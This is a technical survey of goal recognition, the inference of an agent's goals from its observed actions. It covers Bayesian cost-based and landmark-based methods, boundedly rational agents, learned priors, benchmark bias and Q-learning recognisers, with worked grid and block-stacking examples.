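# Goal recognition among multiple agents: inferring what others want, and how much they want it

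## The goal recognition problem and its terms

Goal recognition is the task of using an agent's actions and surroundings to infer what it is trying to achieve. The agent and the observer can each be a person, a robot or a piece of software. The task belongs to artificial intelligence, but computational linguistics and cognitive science study closely related problems. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) lists crime prevention, elder care, education and traffic monitoring among the task's applications.

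Goal recognition matters most where several agents share an environment. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*. An agent that recognises the goals of others can anticipate their behaviour, and so foresee conflicts and chances to help. It can also coordinate with them without communicating. The agent could instead ask others about their goals, but it may have no way to communicate with them, and a rival has reason not to answer honestly.

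Goal recognition is part of the wider field of modelling other agents, which Albrecht and Stone (2018) survey in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*. They define a model as a function that takes part of an interaction's history and predicts a property of the other agent: its next action, its type of strategy, its beliefs or its goals. They treat activity recognition, which turns raw sensor data into named actions, as a separate problem. For instance, activity recognition might label the changing positions of a robot and a ball as a "pass". Goal recognition usually starts from the resulting list of actions.

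### From plan libraries to planners

Early systems relied on plan libraries, which are hand-written collections of recipes linking goals to the actions that serve them. *Generalized Plan Recognition* (Kautz and Allen, 1986) set the terms of the discussion for years. Its method looks for the smallest set of top-level plans that accounts for every observed action. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013; first presented in 1999) uses an imaginary space station to show where this method falls short. Opening access panel 1 and starting generator B can serve either of two goals, more electrical power or more oxygen. The 1986 method returns both explanations and cannot prefer either, even if the crew has just noticed a drop in oxygen. It also cannot use the absence of an action as evidence. If time passes and nobody starts the oxygen generator, a sensible observer would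 consider power the more likely goal.

Charniak and Goldman had answered the first complaint by 1993 by introducing probabilities. But, as Pereira points out, someone with a good deal of domain knowledge still has to encode the possible plans in a library beforehand. According to *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered's 2021 survey of the field's assumptions, three groups independently found a way round this between 2007 and 2010. They gave the observer a model of the environment and let it generate plans, or parts of plans, on demand. Baker and colleagues came to the idea from cognitive science, Pattison and Long from the search for a method that would work in any domain, and Ramírez and Geffner from classical planning, the branch of AI that computes action sequences leading from a known start to a given goal. Ramírez and Geffner's approach has had the most successors. Their *Probabilistic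 Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) describes recognition as "planning in reverse", because an observer receives part of a plan and looks for the goal, whereas a planner receives a goal and looks for a plan.

### The formal problem

Meneguzzi and Pereira (2021), in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, define the task in one sentence: inferring an agent's goal from a set of hypotheses, given a model of how the environment works and a sequence of observations. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, write the same thing as a tuple ⟨Ξ, I, 𝒢, O⟩, where

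- Ξ is the planning domain, which describes the facts that can hold and the actions available, each with its preconditions and effects;
- I is the initial state;
- 𝒢 = {G₁, …, Gₙ} is a finite set of candidate goals;
- O = ⟨a₁, …, aₖ⟩ is the ordered sequence of observed actions.

One member of 𝒢, written G\*, is the true goal, and the observer does not know which. The output is a ranking of the candidates or a probability distribution over them, and ties are allowed.

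Pereira illustrates the definition with lettered blocks on a table. The candidate goals are three towers that spell RED, BED and SAD from top to bottom. The agent lifts D off B and puts it on the table, lifts E off A and stacks it on D, then picks up R and stacks it on E. Anyone who sees all six actions knows that the goal is RED. After only the first four, E is on D, which fits BED just as well. SAD is still possible, but the agent would have to undo some of its work.

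The definition assumes that G\* is on the list of candidate goals. An observer whose list omits the true goal will still divide all its probability among the wrong candidates. Masters and Vered leave goals outside a known set to future work. The definition also does not depend on planning. *GRAIL* (2026), which learns from demonstrations of behaviour, replaces the planning domain and the initial state with a set of states and a set of actions, but keeps the candidate goals and the observations.

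### Goals, plans, intentions, preferences and values

The field uses its terms loosely, so an everyday example helps to define them. A neighbour leaves her house with an empty bag and walks to the bakery. Her goal is a state of the world in which there is bread in her kitchen. Her plan is the sequence of actions that achieves it, which is to walk to the bakery, buy the bread and walk home. Her intention is her commitment to that goal and plan, which keeps her from constantly reconsidering them along the way. A preference is a comparison between options, and she may prefer the baker's bread to the supermarket's. The value of the goal is how much she would give up for it, given her other options. She might walk twenty minutes for the bread, for example, but not an hour.

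Someone watching from a window as a woman goes to buy bread can be fairly confident of her goal by the time she reaches the shop door. The observer learns only that the bread was worth at least this walk and this price to her, which is one reason why a goal's value is harder to infer than the goal itself. The formal definition omits value, since 𝒢 contains states of the world but not how much the agent cares about each.

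Authors do not always distinguish between these terms. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a survey of how AI research might help agents work together, note that preferences are also called payoffs, values, goals, desires, utility functions and reward functions. Goal recognition and plan recognition are also confused. Ramírez and Geffner's founding 2009 paper has "plan recognition" in its title but is about goals. Masters and Vered argue for keeping the distinction, because identifying an agent's plan also identifies its goal, but several plans can lead to the same goal.

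### Bayes' rule and the assumption of rationality

Most observers that return probabilities compute them with Bayes' rule, which Ramírez and Geffner state for goals as

P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G).

P(G) is the prior, the probability of the goal before any observation. P(O | G) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these actions from an agent that has this goal. P(G | O) is the posterior, and α is the constant that makes the posteriors add up to 1.

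Suppose the neighbour goes out only to visit the bakery, with prior probability 0.6, or the railway station, with prior probability 0.4. Left is the short way to the bakery, so she turns left nine times in ten when she wants bread and two times in ten when she wants the station. If she turns left, multiplying each prior by the probability of a left turn gives 0.54 for the bakery and 0.08 for the station. Dividing each by their sum gives posteriors of about 0.87 for the bakery and 0.13 for the station.

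The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the likelihoods, which rest on the assumption that the agent's actions suit its goal, at least roughly. In Ramírez and Geffner's version, an agent with a given goal is more likely to follow a lower-cost plan than a higher-cost one, so a planner can derive the likelihoods from plan costs. Their earlier, stricter method kept a goal only if some optimal plan for it matched the observations. In one of their examples, an agent wanders across an 11 by 11 grid towards one of six goals without taking a shortest path to any of them. The stricter method eliminates all six, including the one the agent eventually reaches, while the later method keeps all six and ranks them by probability.

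"Rational" therefore has at least two meanings in the literature, fully optimal and sensitive to cost, and Masters and Vered prefer the second. They also note that researchers usually judge cost by the observer's model, not the agent's. A neighbour who takes a longer route because she likes the canal is behaving sensibly, but an observer who considers only distance will think she is erratic or going somewhere else.

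Papers commonly assign every goal the same prior probability "without loss of generality". Masters and Vered object that this leaves it unclear whether the method can handle unequal priors, and whether the observer should update the priors after every observation or keep them fixed, a choice that can change the answer.

### What the observer assumes before it starts

Masters and Vered count twenty assumptions that researchers make, often without stating them. Researchers usually assume the simplest case, in which one agent has one unchanging goal, the world changes only when the agent acts, and the observer shares the agent's model of that world. Four of these assumptions matter throughout the rest of this report.

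In most of the goal recognition literature, "partial observation" means that some actions are missing from the record. Gusmão and colleagues define the observations as an ordered subsequence of the agent's full plan, so an observer who sees the third, fourth and ninth of ten actions has 30% of the plan and no information about the other seven actions. Elsewhere in AI, the same phrase describes a limited view of each moment, as in poker, where a player sees the bets but not the other players' hands. "Noise" also has two meanings. It can mean reports of events that never happened, say from a faulty sensor, or real but inefficient behaviour. A method that handles one kind of noise may fail on the other.

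Goal recognition can be offline or online. An offline observer has the whole record of actions before it begins, as an investigator does after a crash. An online observer receives actions one at a time and has to keep revising its answer, as a driver does when watching the car ahead. Recognition usually has to be online when the world changes by itself.

"Multi-agent" goal recognition can mean inferring the goals of several agents, the common purpose of a group, or the goal of a single agent among others. The presence of others matters in practice even when the observer follows only one agent. In a crowd, an agent may step aside because someone is in the way, and an observer who ignores the crowd will read the sidestep as evidence about the agent's goal.

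The last choice is about what the observed agent knows and wants. In keyhole recognition, the agent is unaware of the observer or indifferent to it. In intended recognition, the agent knows it is being observed and cooperates by making its purpose easy to recognize. Goldman and colleagues and Kautz both credit this pair of terms to Cohen, Perrault and Allen in 1981. Pereira adds obstructed recognition, in which the agent knows it is being observed and deliberately interferes. Masters and Vered call their third type deceptive, which includes an agent that hints at one goal while pursuing another. Keyhole recognition is the default, but assuming it is risky. The neighbour's left turn is good evidence of her goal if she doesn't know anyone is looking, but it may be no evidence at all if she is planning a surprise party and knows that the guest of honour is at the window.

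### Measures of success

Accuracy is usually defined as the share of test problems in which the true goal is among those the observer returns as most likely. An observer can score 100% by returning every candidate goal each time, so researchers also report the spread, which is the average number of goals returned. Gusmão and colleagues combine the two into precision, which for each problem is 1 divided by the number of goals returned if the true goal is among them, and 0 otherwise.

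Ramírez and Geffner's results show why both numbers are necessary. In one of their test domains, the agent stacks six blocks to spell one of 20 words. When their method used an optimal planner and was given only 10% of the actions, the true word was always among its top candidates, but an average of six words tied for first. When the method was given every action, the average fell to 1.13.

Papers define accuracy differently. Abdelwahed and colleagues treat each candidate goal as a separate true-or-false judgement and report the share of judgements that are correct. With 20 candidates, an observer that names only one goal, and the wrong one, misjudges both that goal and the true goal but gets the other 18 right. It scores 90% on this measure and zero on the usual one, so accuracy figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

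An online observer also has to recognize the true goal early enough to act on it. Timeliness is measured here by the step from which the true goal ranks first alone and stays there. On the 11-by-11 grid, with equal priors, goals A, B and C rank first until step 3, and C and D rank first after step 7. The true goal, E, ranks first alone only after step 11. A partner or rival who had to commit at step 7 would have prepared for the wrong destination.

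All of these scores depend on the test problems, and the standard ones are easier than they look. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that the existing collections come from similar planners and do not test different routes to the same goal. They generated five plans for each goal and ran a leading recogniser on them. With half the actions visible, its precision was 90% when success meant solving at least one of the five versions, but 54% when it meant solving all five. The second figure is a better guide to the method's reliability in practice, because real agents do not all plan alike.

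### What ignorance costs: the one-sided assurance game

Dafoe and colleagues use a small game to show what is at stake when agents could gain by cooperating. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column works on C | Column works on D |
|---|---|---|
| Row works on C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row works on D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

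Column prefers C whatever Row does. Choosing C gives Column 1 if Row joins in and 0.5 if Row does not, while the other problem gives Column 0 either way. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work together. If Row knows Column's preference, Row can predict that Column will choose C. Row's best reply is also C, and both receive 1, the most that either can get.

Suppose that Row does not know Column's preferences and thinks the two choices equally likely. Row's expected payoff is then 0.45 from working on C and 0.5 from working on D. Row chooses D and Column chooses C as always, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5. Neither was hostile or made an error of reasoning. Row would have chosen C if it had been a little over 52% sure, instead of 50%, that Column would.

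Row can close a gap of that size by observing Column. Say Row notices Column requesting a dataset, and a researcher set on C is three times as likely to make that request as one set on D. By Bayes' rule, Row's probability that Column is set on C rises from 50% to 75%, so C is now worth 0.725 to Row and D only 0.25. Row only needs to learn which problem Column prefers. How much Column would pay to work on it doesn't affect Row's best move in this game, though it would if the two had to agree on a price.

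## Ranking possible goals by what the observed actions cost

The research game in the previous section gave Row the likelihoods. A real observer has to work them out, and one common way is to compare costs. If an agent's actions lie on a direct route to one goal but would be a detour on the way to another, the first goal explains them better, and the longer the detour, the greater its advantage.

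### From plan costs to likelihoods

Ramírez and Geffner apply this idea to each candidate goal G in four steps.

1. A planner finds the cheapest plan that reaches G and contains the observed actions in the observed order. Other actions may come in between, so the record can have gaps. Call the cost of this plan c(G, O).
2. The planner finds the cheapest plan that reaches G without containing the whole observed sequence. This plan may share some of the observed actions, but it has to miss at least one or take them in another order. Call its cost c(G, ¬O).
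3. The observer subtracts one from the other: Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O).
4. The observer turns the difference into a likelihood: P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)).

Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the priors. If Δ is zero, the agent could have acted differently at the same cost, and the likelihood is 0.5. If Δ is negative, acting differently would have cost more, and the likelihood moves towards 1. If Δ is positive, the agent's actions cost more than they needed to, assuming G is its goal, and the likelihood moves towards 0.

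The rationality parameter β controls how fast the likelihood falls as a detour gets longer. With β at 1, a detour of two steps lowers the likelihood to 0.12. With β at 0.1, it is still 0.45, because such a careless agent often takes detours. With β at 0, the actions give no information about the goal. Ramírez and Geffner use one constant value of β for every goal and do not estimate it from the agent's behaviour.

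An ordinary planner accepts a start and a goal but not a record of observations, so the method encodes the record in the planning problem. For each observed action, it adds a fact that becomes true only when the agent performs that action after all the earlier observed ones. Requiring a possible goal G together with the last of these facts yields a plan that fits the record, while requiring G with that fact still false yields one that does not. Any off-the-shelf planner can solve both problems.

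The drawback is computing time. In the block-tower tests, each task had 20 candidate words, which required solving 40 planning problems. With half the actions visible, an optimal planner took an average of 1,423 seconds per task and always ranked the true word among the top candidates. A greedy planner, which stops at the first plan it finds, took 53 seconds but ranked the true word among the top candidates in only 54% of tasks. A planner that kept improving its plans for up to 240 seconds matched the optimal one.

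### A cheaper formula for movement

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, replace the awkward second planning problem with an easier one. They compare the cheapest plan that fits the observations with the cheapest plan of any kind:

extra cost = c(G, O) − c(G).

Replacing the cost of the best plan that avoids the observed actions with c(G), the cost of the best plan overall, usually makes no difference. If the observed actions are wasteful for G, no lowest-cost plan contains them, so the best plan overall is also the best plan that avoids them. The two formulas also agree if G has several lowest-cost plans and at least one avoids the observed actions. They differ only when every lowest-cost plan for G contains those actions. With c(G), the observer can compute this term once, before the agent appears, and recognition takes less than half the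 time.

The idea of extra cost predates the use of probabilities. Ramírez and Geffner's stricter method, from *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), amounts to keeping a goal only if its extra cost is zero. They illustrate it in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016) with a floor plan. An agent starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it go from A to B and later from F to G. Some shortest routes to I and K include both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so the method rules out C.

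In a grid example of the graded version, an agent starts at (0,0), each step costs 1, and the candidate goals are A at (6,0), B at (0,6) and C at (6,6). The agent takes three steps east and then one step north.

| Goal | Cheapest route from the start | Extra cost after three steps east | Extra cost after the step north | Posterior after the step north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (6,0) | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.12 |
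| B (0,6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.002 |
| C (6,6) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |

The first three steps are on the way to both A and C, so those goals tie. An agent bound for B would waste six steps, three going the wrong way and three coming back. The step north breaks the tie in favor of C, because an agent bound for C needs to go north anyway, while one bound for A would waste two steps going north and then back south.

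The last column assumes equal priors, β = 1 and likelihoods proportional to e^(−β × extra cost). The weights are e⁻² ≈ 0.135 for A, e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.002 for B and 1 for C, and dividing each by their sum gives the posteriors. If the observer thought the agent was more careless and set β = 0.5, the posterior for C would be only 0.71. Ramírez and Geffner's formula, with β = 1, gives 0.19 for A, 0.004 for B and 0.80 for C. All three calculations rank the goals in the same order, but an observer who needs to be 85% sure before acting would act only on the first.

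### The tie between A and C

After the three steps east, the two formulas also rank the goals differently. The only six-step route to A is the straight line, and any route that misses an observed step takes at least eight. Ramírez and Geffner's difference is therefore −2 for A. It is 0 for C, because many twelve-step routes to C miss an observed step. With equal priors and β = 1, the probability is 0.64 for A and 0.36 for C.

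Masters and Sardina prove that their formula can change the ranking only in cases like this one, where the observed actions fit an optimal route to each of several goals and are part of every optimal route to at least one of them. They consider a tie arguably the natural answer. Bayes' rule supports Ramírez and Geffner's ranking here, because an efficient agent bound for A has to start with three steps east, while one bound for C could start in many other ways. The three steps are therefore better evidence for A.

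The posterior of 0.64 for A is probably too low. Of the 924 shortest routes to C, only 84, or one in eleven, begin with three steps east. If the agent picks among shortest routes at random, the posterior for A is 11/12, or about 0.92. Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives a lower figure because it compares only the best plan that fits the observations with the best plan that doesn't, ignoring how many other plans there are. They acknowledge that if a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observations, the formula makes the observations as likely as not, when the odds should be three to one against. The posterior for A after the same three steps is therefore 0.50, 0.64 or 0.92, depending on how the observer counts plans.

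### Recognition from the current position alone

Masters and Sardina's second simplification removes the agent's history. However the agent reached its present position n, the steps it has already taken cost the same whichever goal it has. They cancel out when the observer compares goals, leaving

c(n, G) − c(start, G).

At (3,1) this gives −2 for A, 2 for B and −4 for C. Adding the four steps already taken gives the 2, 6 and 0 in the table. The observer needs only the agent's entry point and current position. Masters and Sardina imagine an airport where the operator works out in advance which boarding gate is most likely from every spot, then makes spot checks without following anyone.

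The same reasoning gives a radius around each goal within which that goal is certain to rank first. To find it, the observer computes

½ [c(G, G′) + c(start, G) − c(start, G′)]

for every rival goal G′ and takes the smallest result. On the grid, C has a radius of 6, so C leads at every point less than six steps from it. It may lead further out too, as it does at (3,1), which is eight steps away. The radius of A is zero. Even when the agent is standing on A, the formula cannot separate an agent that has arrived from one that is passing through on its way to C.

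The shortcut works on a map because the agent's position fully describes its state. It isn't guaranteed to work for tasks like block stacking, where one observed action leaves much of the state unknown.

Ignoring history also has a drawback. Suppose the agent wanders for ten steps before reaching (3,1), when four would have been enough. The extra steps count equally against every goal, so C stays at 0.88. Under Ramírez and Geffner's formula, C even rises from 0.80 to 0.88. A sensible observer would become less confident after seeing an agent waste six steps, because its behaviour no longer fits any goal well. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) measure how suboptimal the agent is and use a formula that adjusts the observer's confidence accordingly.

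### Counting landmarks instead of planning

All these methods need to run a planner or a route-finder for every goal. To avoid most of that work, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2016), in *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition*, used landmarks, the facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include. Before a box can be flown out of a city, for example, a truck carrying it has to be at the airport. The more of a goal's landmarks an agent has reached, the more likely the observer considers that goal. They reported that their method was an order of magnitude faster than the best existing ones, and more accurate.

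*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) gives the fullest account. The program works backwards from the goal. If every action that produces a necessary fact has the same precondition, that precondition is a possible landmark. To confirm it, the program deletes all the actions that could produce it and checks whether the goal can still be reached in a simplified problem where actions never undo anything. If the goal can't be reached, the precondition is a landmark. This check is fast, but the program may miss some landmarks, because finding all of them is as hard as planning.

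The program then counts a landmark as achieved if it held at the start or appears in the preconditions or effects of an observed action. It also counts any landmark that must have come before an achieved one. For example, if an agent has to pass through places 1, 2 and 3 in that order and the observer sees it only at 3, the program counts 1 and 2 as well.

A candidate goal usually consists of several facts, or sub-goals, and the score is the average progress towards them:

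score(G) = (1 / |G|) × Σ (landmarks achieved for g / all landmarks for g),

where the sum runs over the sub-goals g in G, and |G| is their number. The worked example uses the lettered blocks from the previous section, with RED, BED and SAD as the candidate words. The observer sees only two actions: the agent lifts E off A and stacks it on D. RED has four sub-goals. R must be clear (1 of 1 landmarks achieved), E must be on D (3 of 3), R must be on E (1 of 3) and D must be on the table (1 of 3). The score is (1 + 1 + ⅓ + ⅓) / 4, or about 0.67.

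Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi also use a simple ratio to filter out unlikely goals, and they give a version that weights each landmark by its rarity. A landmark's weight is 1 divided by the number of candidate goals that share it, so a landmark shared by three goals has a weight of ⅓.

| | RED | BED | SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks achieved | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| Average over sub-goals | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
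| Weighted by rarity | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The agent is spelling RED, which ranks first each time. But the observed actions fit BED equally well, and RED ranks higher only because R was already clear and on the table before the agent moved. The last two rows also rank SAD above BED, although an agent spelling SAD would have to undo its last move. The cost difference would count that wasted work against SAD, but a landmark score mostly measures how much of a goal is complete and is much less sensitive to actions that work against the goal.

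Landmarks also help little where many routes are open, so the method works best in tasks with unavoidable stages. On the 6-by-6 walk above, an agent can reach each goal without passing through any particular square in between. The only landmarks are therefore the start and the goal itself, and all three goals tie until the agent arrives at one.

Landmark methods are much faster in such tasks. After extracting the landmarks, the program only has to count them, which takes time proportional to their number. In *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition*, Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2021) measured between 0.17 and 0.36 seconds per problem for a landmark method on block-stacking problems from Ramírez and Geffner's collection. The greedy planner took 53 seconds in 2010. Newer hardware explains only part of the difference.

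If the observer sees every action without error and no candidate goal is part of another, landmark scoring is guaranteed to give the true goal the highest score, though other goals may tie with it. The guarantee does not hold if some actions are missing from the record. Landmark scoring has since become a standard baseline for other methods, including the language models discussed in a later section.

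### Agents that plan imperfectly

The parameter β allows for inefficient agents but treats their inefficiency as random, whereas people often make mistakes because they did not think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a maze of locked doors, where each key works once and the goal is one of three coloured gems. An agent that wants the blue gem uses its first key on the nearest door, not realising that it should have collected two more keys first, and can no longer get the gem. A human observer would see opening that door as strong evidence that the agent wants the blue gem, but a method based on plan costs rules out this true goal because no plan for reaching it fits the observations any more.

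Their solution is to model how the agent plans. The agent draws a random search budget, which is the number of situations it will consider before it stops searching. It then searches for a plan, with some randomness in which options it explores, and chooses the most promising partial plan it finds. An agent with a small budget overlooks the second door. The agent follows its plan until the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, and then plans again.

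Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, runs this model forwards many times. Each run, called a particle, pairs a guessed goal with a guessed partial plan. When a new observation arrives, particles that predicted it gain weight relative to the others. Each goal's posterior probability is its share of the total weight. The program extends a particle's plan only when the agent reaches its end, so it never has to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

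They compared it with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal by assuming that the agent usually picks the best next action but sometimes slips at random. This baseline has to compute good actions for each goal beforehand. They also gave a second version the test paths in advance, to make sure that it had computed the relevant actions, though no real observer could have those paths. The table gives the share of problems in which the true goal ranked first, after a quarter and after three quarters of the agent's path.

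| Setting | Inverse plan search | Baseline | Baseline that saw the paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 53%, then 67% | 33%, then 92% | 42%, then 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 74%, then 74% | 33%, then 33% | 44%, then 80% |
| Block words (5 goals) | 78%, then 91% | 42%, then 56% | 73%, then 96% |
| Network intrusion (20 goals) | 65%, then 87% | 5%, then 5% | 94%, then 100% |

The baseline did no better than guessing in the maze (33%) and the intrusion task (5%), because its advance computation had not finished after 250,000 iterations. These two rows therefore show that inverse plan search is practical on problems where the baseline is not, but they are little evidence about which model of human error is right. In the maze, inverse plan search averaged 0.86 seconds per step and the baseline averaged 154.

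A comparison with human judgements gives more direct evidence about the model of error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the agent's goal at intervals along ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. The new method's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for the baseline given the paths. On one path, the agent walks towards the yellow gem, then turns back for a second key that it needs for the blue one. At that point, both the people and the new method switched to blue. The baseline still favoured yellow because it assumes that the agent slips at random, and such an agent may well undo its last few steps by accident. The pilot was small, but this explanation for the gap is convincing.

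The method depends on a reasonable guess about how the agent plans. The inefficient test paths came from the same planning model that the observer used, with the same settings. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues changed the agent's planning but not the observer's assumptions, accuracy late in the path usually changed little, but in block words it fell from 87% to 43% when the agent used a cruder way of judging its progress. On paths from five people, this accuracy was 79% in the maze and 73% in block words. The model also treats every detour as a mistake and never as a preference, a problem discussed in a later section.

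### Learning the priors from past episodes

So far every candidate goal has started with the same prior. An observer who meets the same agent repeatedly can do better. Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi estimate the priors by running a landmark method on a series of past episodes and counting how often it returns each goal. An episode counts only if the true goal, which the observer learns afterwards, was among those returned. The prior is

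P(G) = (k + count of G) / (k × number of goals + total count).

The constant k, set to 1, adds one imaginary episode for each goal. Without it, a goal that the agent had never pursued would have a prior of zero, and no evidence could raise it.

Suppose that the walker on the grid has gone to A eight times, to C twice and never to B, and that the observer recognised the goal correctly each time. The priors are 9/13 for A, 3/13 for C and 1/13 for B. After three steps east, where A and C tied under equal priors, A has a probability of 0.75 and C has 0.25. After the step north, C has 0.71 and A has 0.29. C had 0.88 at this point under equal priors, so the walker's habits still lower C's probability, but a single step in the wrong direction for A outweighs them.

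In the experiments, learned priors helped most when the observer saw few of the agent's actions. With 10% of the actions visible in block stacking, the observer identified the right word in 21.9% of problems using equal priors. Learned priors raised this to 67.9% if the agent had pursued the same goal in every past episode, and to 43.9% if it had pursued a favourite goal half the time and otherwise chosen other words, mostly ones similar to the favourite. With 30% of the actions visible, accuracy was 39.3% with equal priors, 96.5% with learned priors for the single-goal agent, and 83.6% with learned priors for the agent with a favourite.

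When every action was visible, the priors of the agent with varied goals lowered accuracy from 100% to 65.6%. The likelihood formula may explain the drop. Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi set the likelihood equal to the share of a goal's landmarks that the observer has seen. A finished goal scores 1, but a similar word with nine of its ten landmarks seen scores 0.9, so a slightly higher prior is enough to rank the wrong word first. The cost formula is less vulnerable because its likelihoods fall exponentially with the number of wasted steps.

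The estimated priors were rough. In block stacking with 10% of the actions visible, the largest error in any goal's prior averaged 0.315 for the agent with varied goals. Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi blame the small number of episodes, ten for each candidate goal. Their counting rule may add to the error, since it leaves out episodes that the program failed to recognise and so underestimates how common hard-to-recognise goals are. An observer who learns the true goal after each episode could count those goals instead.

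The learned priors, which they describe as the agent's preferences, strictly record only how often the agent pursues each goal. Someone may visit a bakery every morning and a hospital once in ten years without caring more about bread than about medical treatment.

### Test data from a single kind of planner

The accuracy figures for landmark methods come largely from the standard test problems, which similar planners produced. These planners build a plan forwards from the start, extending whichever option looks most promising, and supply one plan per task. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate the problem using a tower of blocks that spells "draw". They generated five plans for building it and hid half the actions in each, and the landmark method recognised the word in only one.

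In the fairer test, the five plans for each goal came from a top-k planner, which returns the k lowest-cost plans instead of the single plan an ordinary planner returns. The previous section gave the results with half the actions visible, but the problem is worst when the observer sees the fewest actions. The table gives precision for three definitions of success.

| Actions visible | At least one of five versions solved | At least three | All five |
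|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 78% | 61% | 35% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

The results in the bottom row are what one would expect from landmarks. Every plan for a goal passes through all of that goal's landmarks, so an observer who sees every action finds them all, whichever plan the agent chose. When some actions are missing from the record, the result depends on which landmarks the visible actions reveal, and that varies from plan to plan.

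Abdelwahed and colleagues conclude that the older data made the recogniser look too accurate. On that data its accuracy, measured as the share of correct true-or-false judgements about goals, was 85% with a tenth of the actions visible and 95% with half. On the new data it was 76% and 91%. But the new results count as a success only if the recogniser succeeds on all five versions, which is harder than succeeding on one, whichever planner made the data. If success means solving at least three of the five, accuracy on the new data is 82% and 97%, close to the old figures. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the older plans were unusually easy.

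The drop from one version to five is stronger evidence, but for a different point, that a recogniser often misses a goal from one plan after identifying it from another. However, the program that built the dataset chose at random which actions to hide in each version, so some of the five versions may have been harder only because they lost more informative actions. Testing each plan with many different random gaps would separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the missing actions. Abdelwahed and colleagues tested only the landmark method, so it is unclear whether methods that compare plan costs would do better on the same five plans.

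## Recognising goals with learned policies and language models

The methods in the previous section all start from a description of the environment, which often nobody can write. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) gives the example of a robot that fetches utensils for a cook without asking for instructions. An expert would have to describe everything the cook might do with every object in the kitchen. Any gap in the description could make ordinary behaviour look impossible. The robot might also have to run a planner for every dish each time the cook moved.

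*A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to recognise goals without such a description. The observer can learn an approximate model from records of past behaviour and apply the planning methods to it. It can also learn directly how behaviour relates to goals, which usually takes either a large collection of examples or a simulator to practise in.

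### Learning what each action is worth

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi's method, GRAQL (Goal Recognition as Q-Learning), trains one such learner for each candidate goal before the observed agent appears. Each learner receives a reward of 100 for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise. It fills in a table, Q(s, a), which estimates the future reward from taking action a in state s. Each extra step before the reward lowers the reward's value by 10%.

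In the grid from the previous section, goal A is at (6,0), B is at (0,6) and C is at (6,6), and an agent is at (3,0). If the agent is bound for A, a step east is worth 81 (100 × 0.9²), because two more steps remain after it, and a step north is worth 66, because four remain. If the agent is bound for C, either step leaves eight more and is worth 43.

To recognise a goal, the program looks up the observed actions in each goal's table. Amado and colleagues tried three ways of comparing the tables:

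- MaxUtil adds up the values of the observed actions and picks the goal with the highest total.
- The KL measure turns each table into a policy, in which an action's probability is its share of the total value of all actions in that state. It then measures how far this policy is from one that always takes the observed actions.
- The divergence point is the first observed action to which a goal's policy gives a probability of 10% or less. The later it comes, the better the goal fits.

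The first of these, MaxUtil, is biased towards nearby goals because values rise as an agent gets closer to a goal. Suppose the agent again takes three steps east and one north. Fully trained tables give totals of 263 for A, 173 for B and 148 for C, so MaxUtil picks A and puts C last, although C is the only goal for which no step was wasted. The KL measure avoids this bias because a policy compares each action only with the alternatives in the same state. From (3,0), the probability of going north is 0.28 under the policy for C and 0.24 under the policy for A. These are close because a step the wrong way keeps 81% of the value of a step the right way, so the observer in effect assumes a careless agent, as it would with a low β.

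Amado and colleagues tested GRAQL on block stacking, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and a grid, with ten problems in each and four candidate goals per problem. They chose goals that were close together, which makes recognition harder but also limits the bias of MaxUtil. They trained each learner for only 500 episodes. The table compares the F-scores of two of the measures with those of Ramírez and Geffner's planner-based method. The F-score is high only if the answer includes the true goal and few others.

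| Setting | Actions visible | MaxUtil | KL | Planner-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 10% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Blocks | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hanoi | 10% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Hanoi | 100% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Grid | 10% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Grid | 100% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

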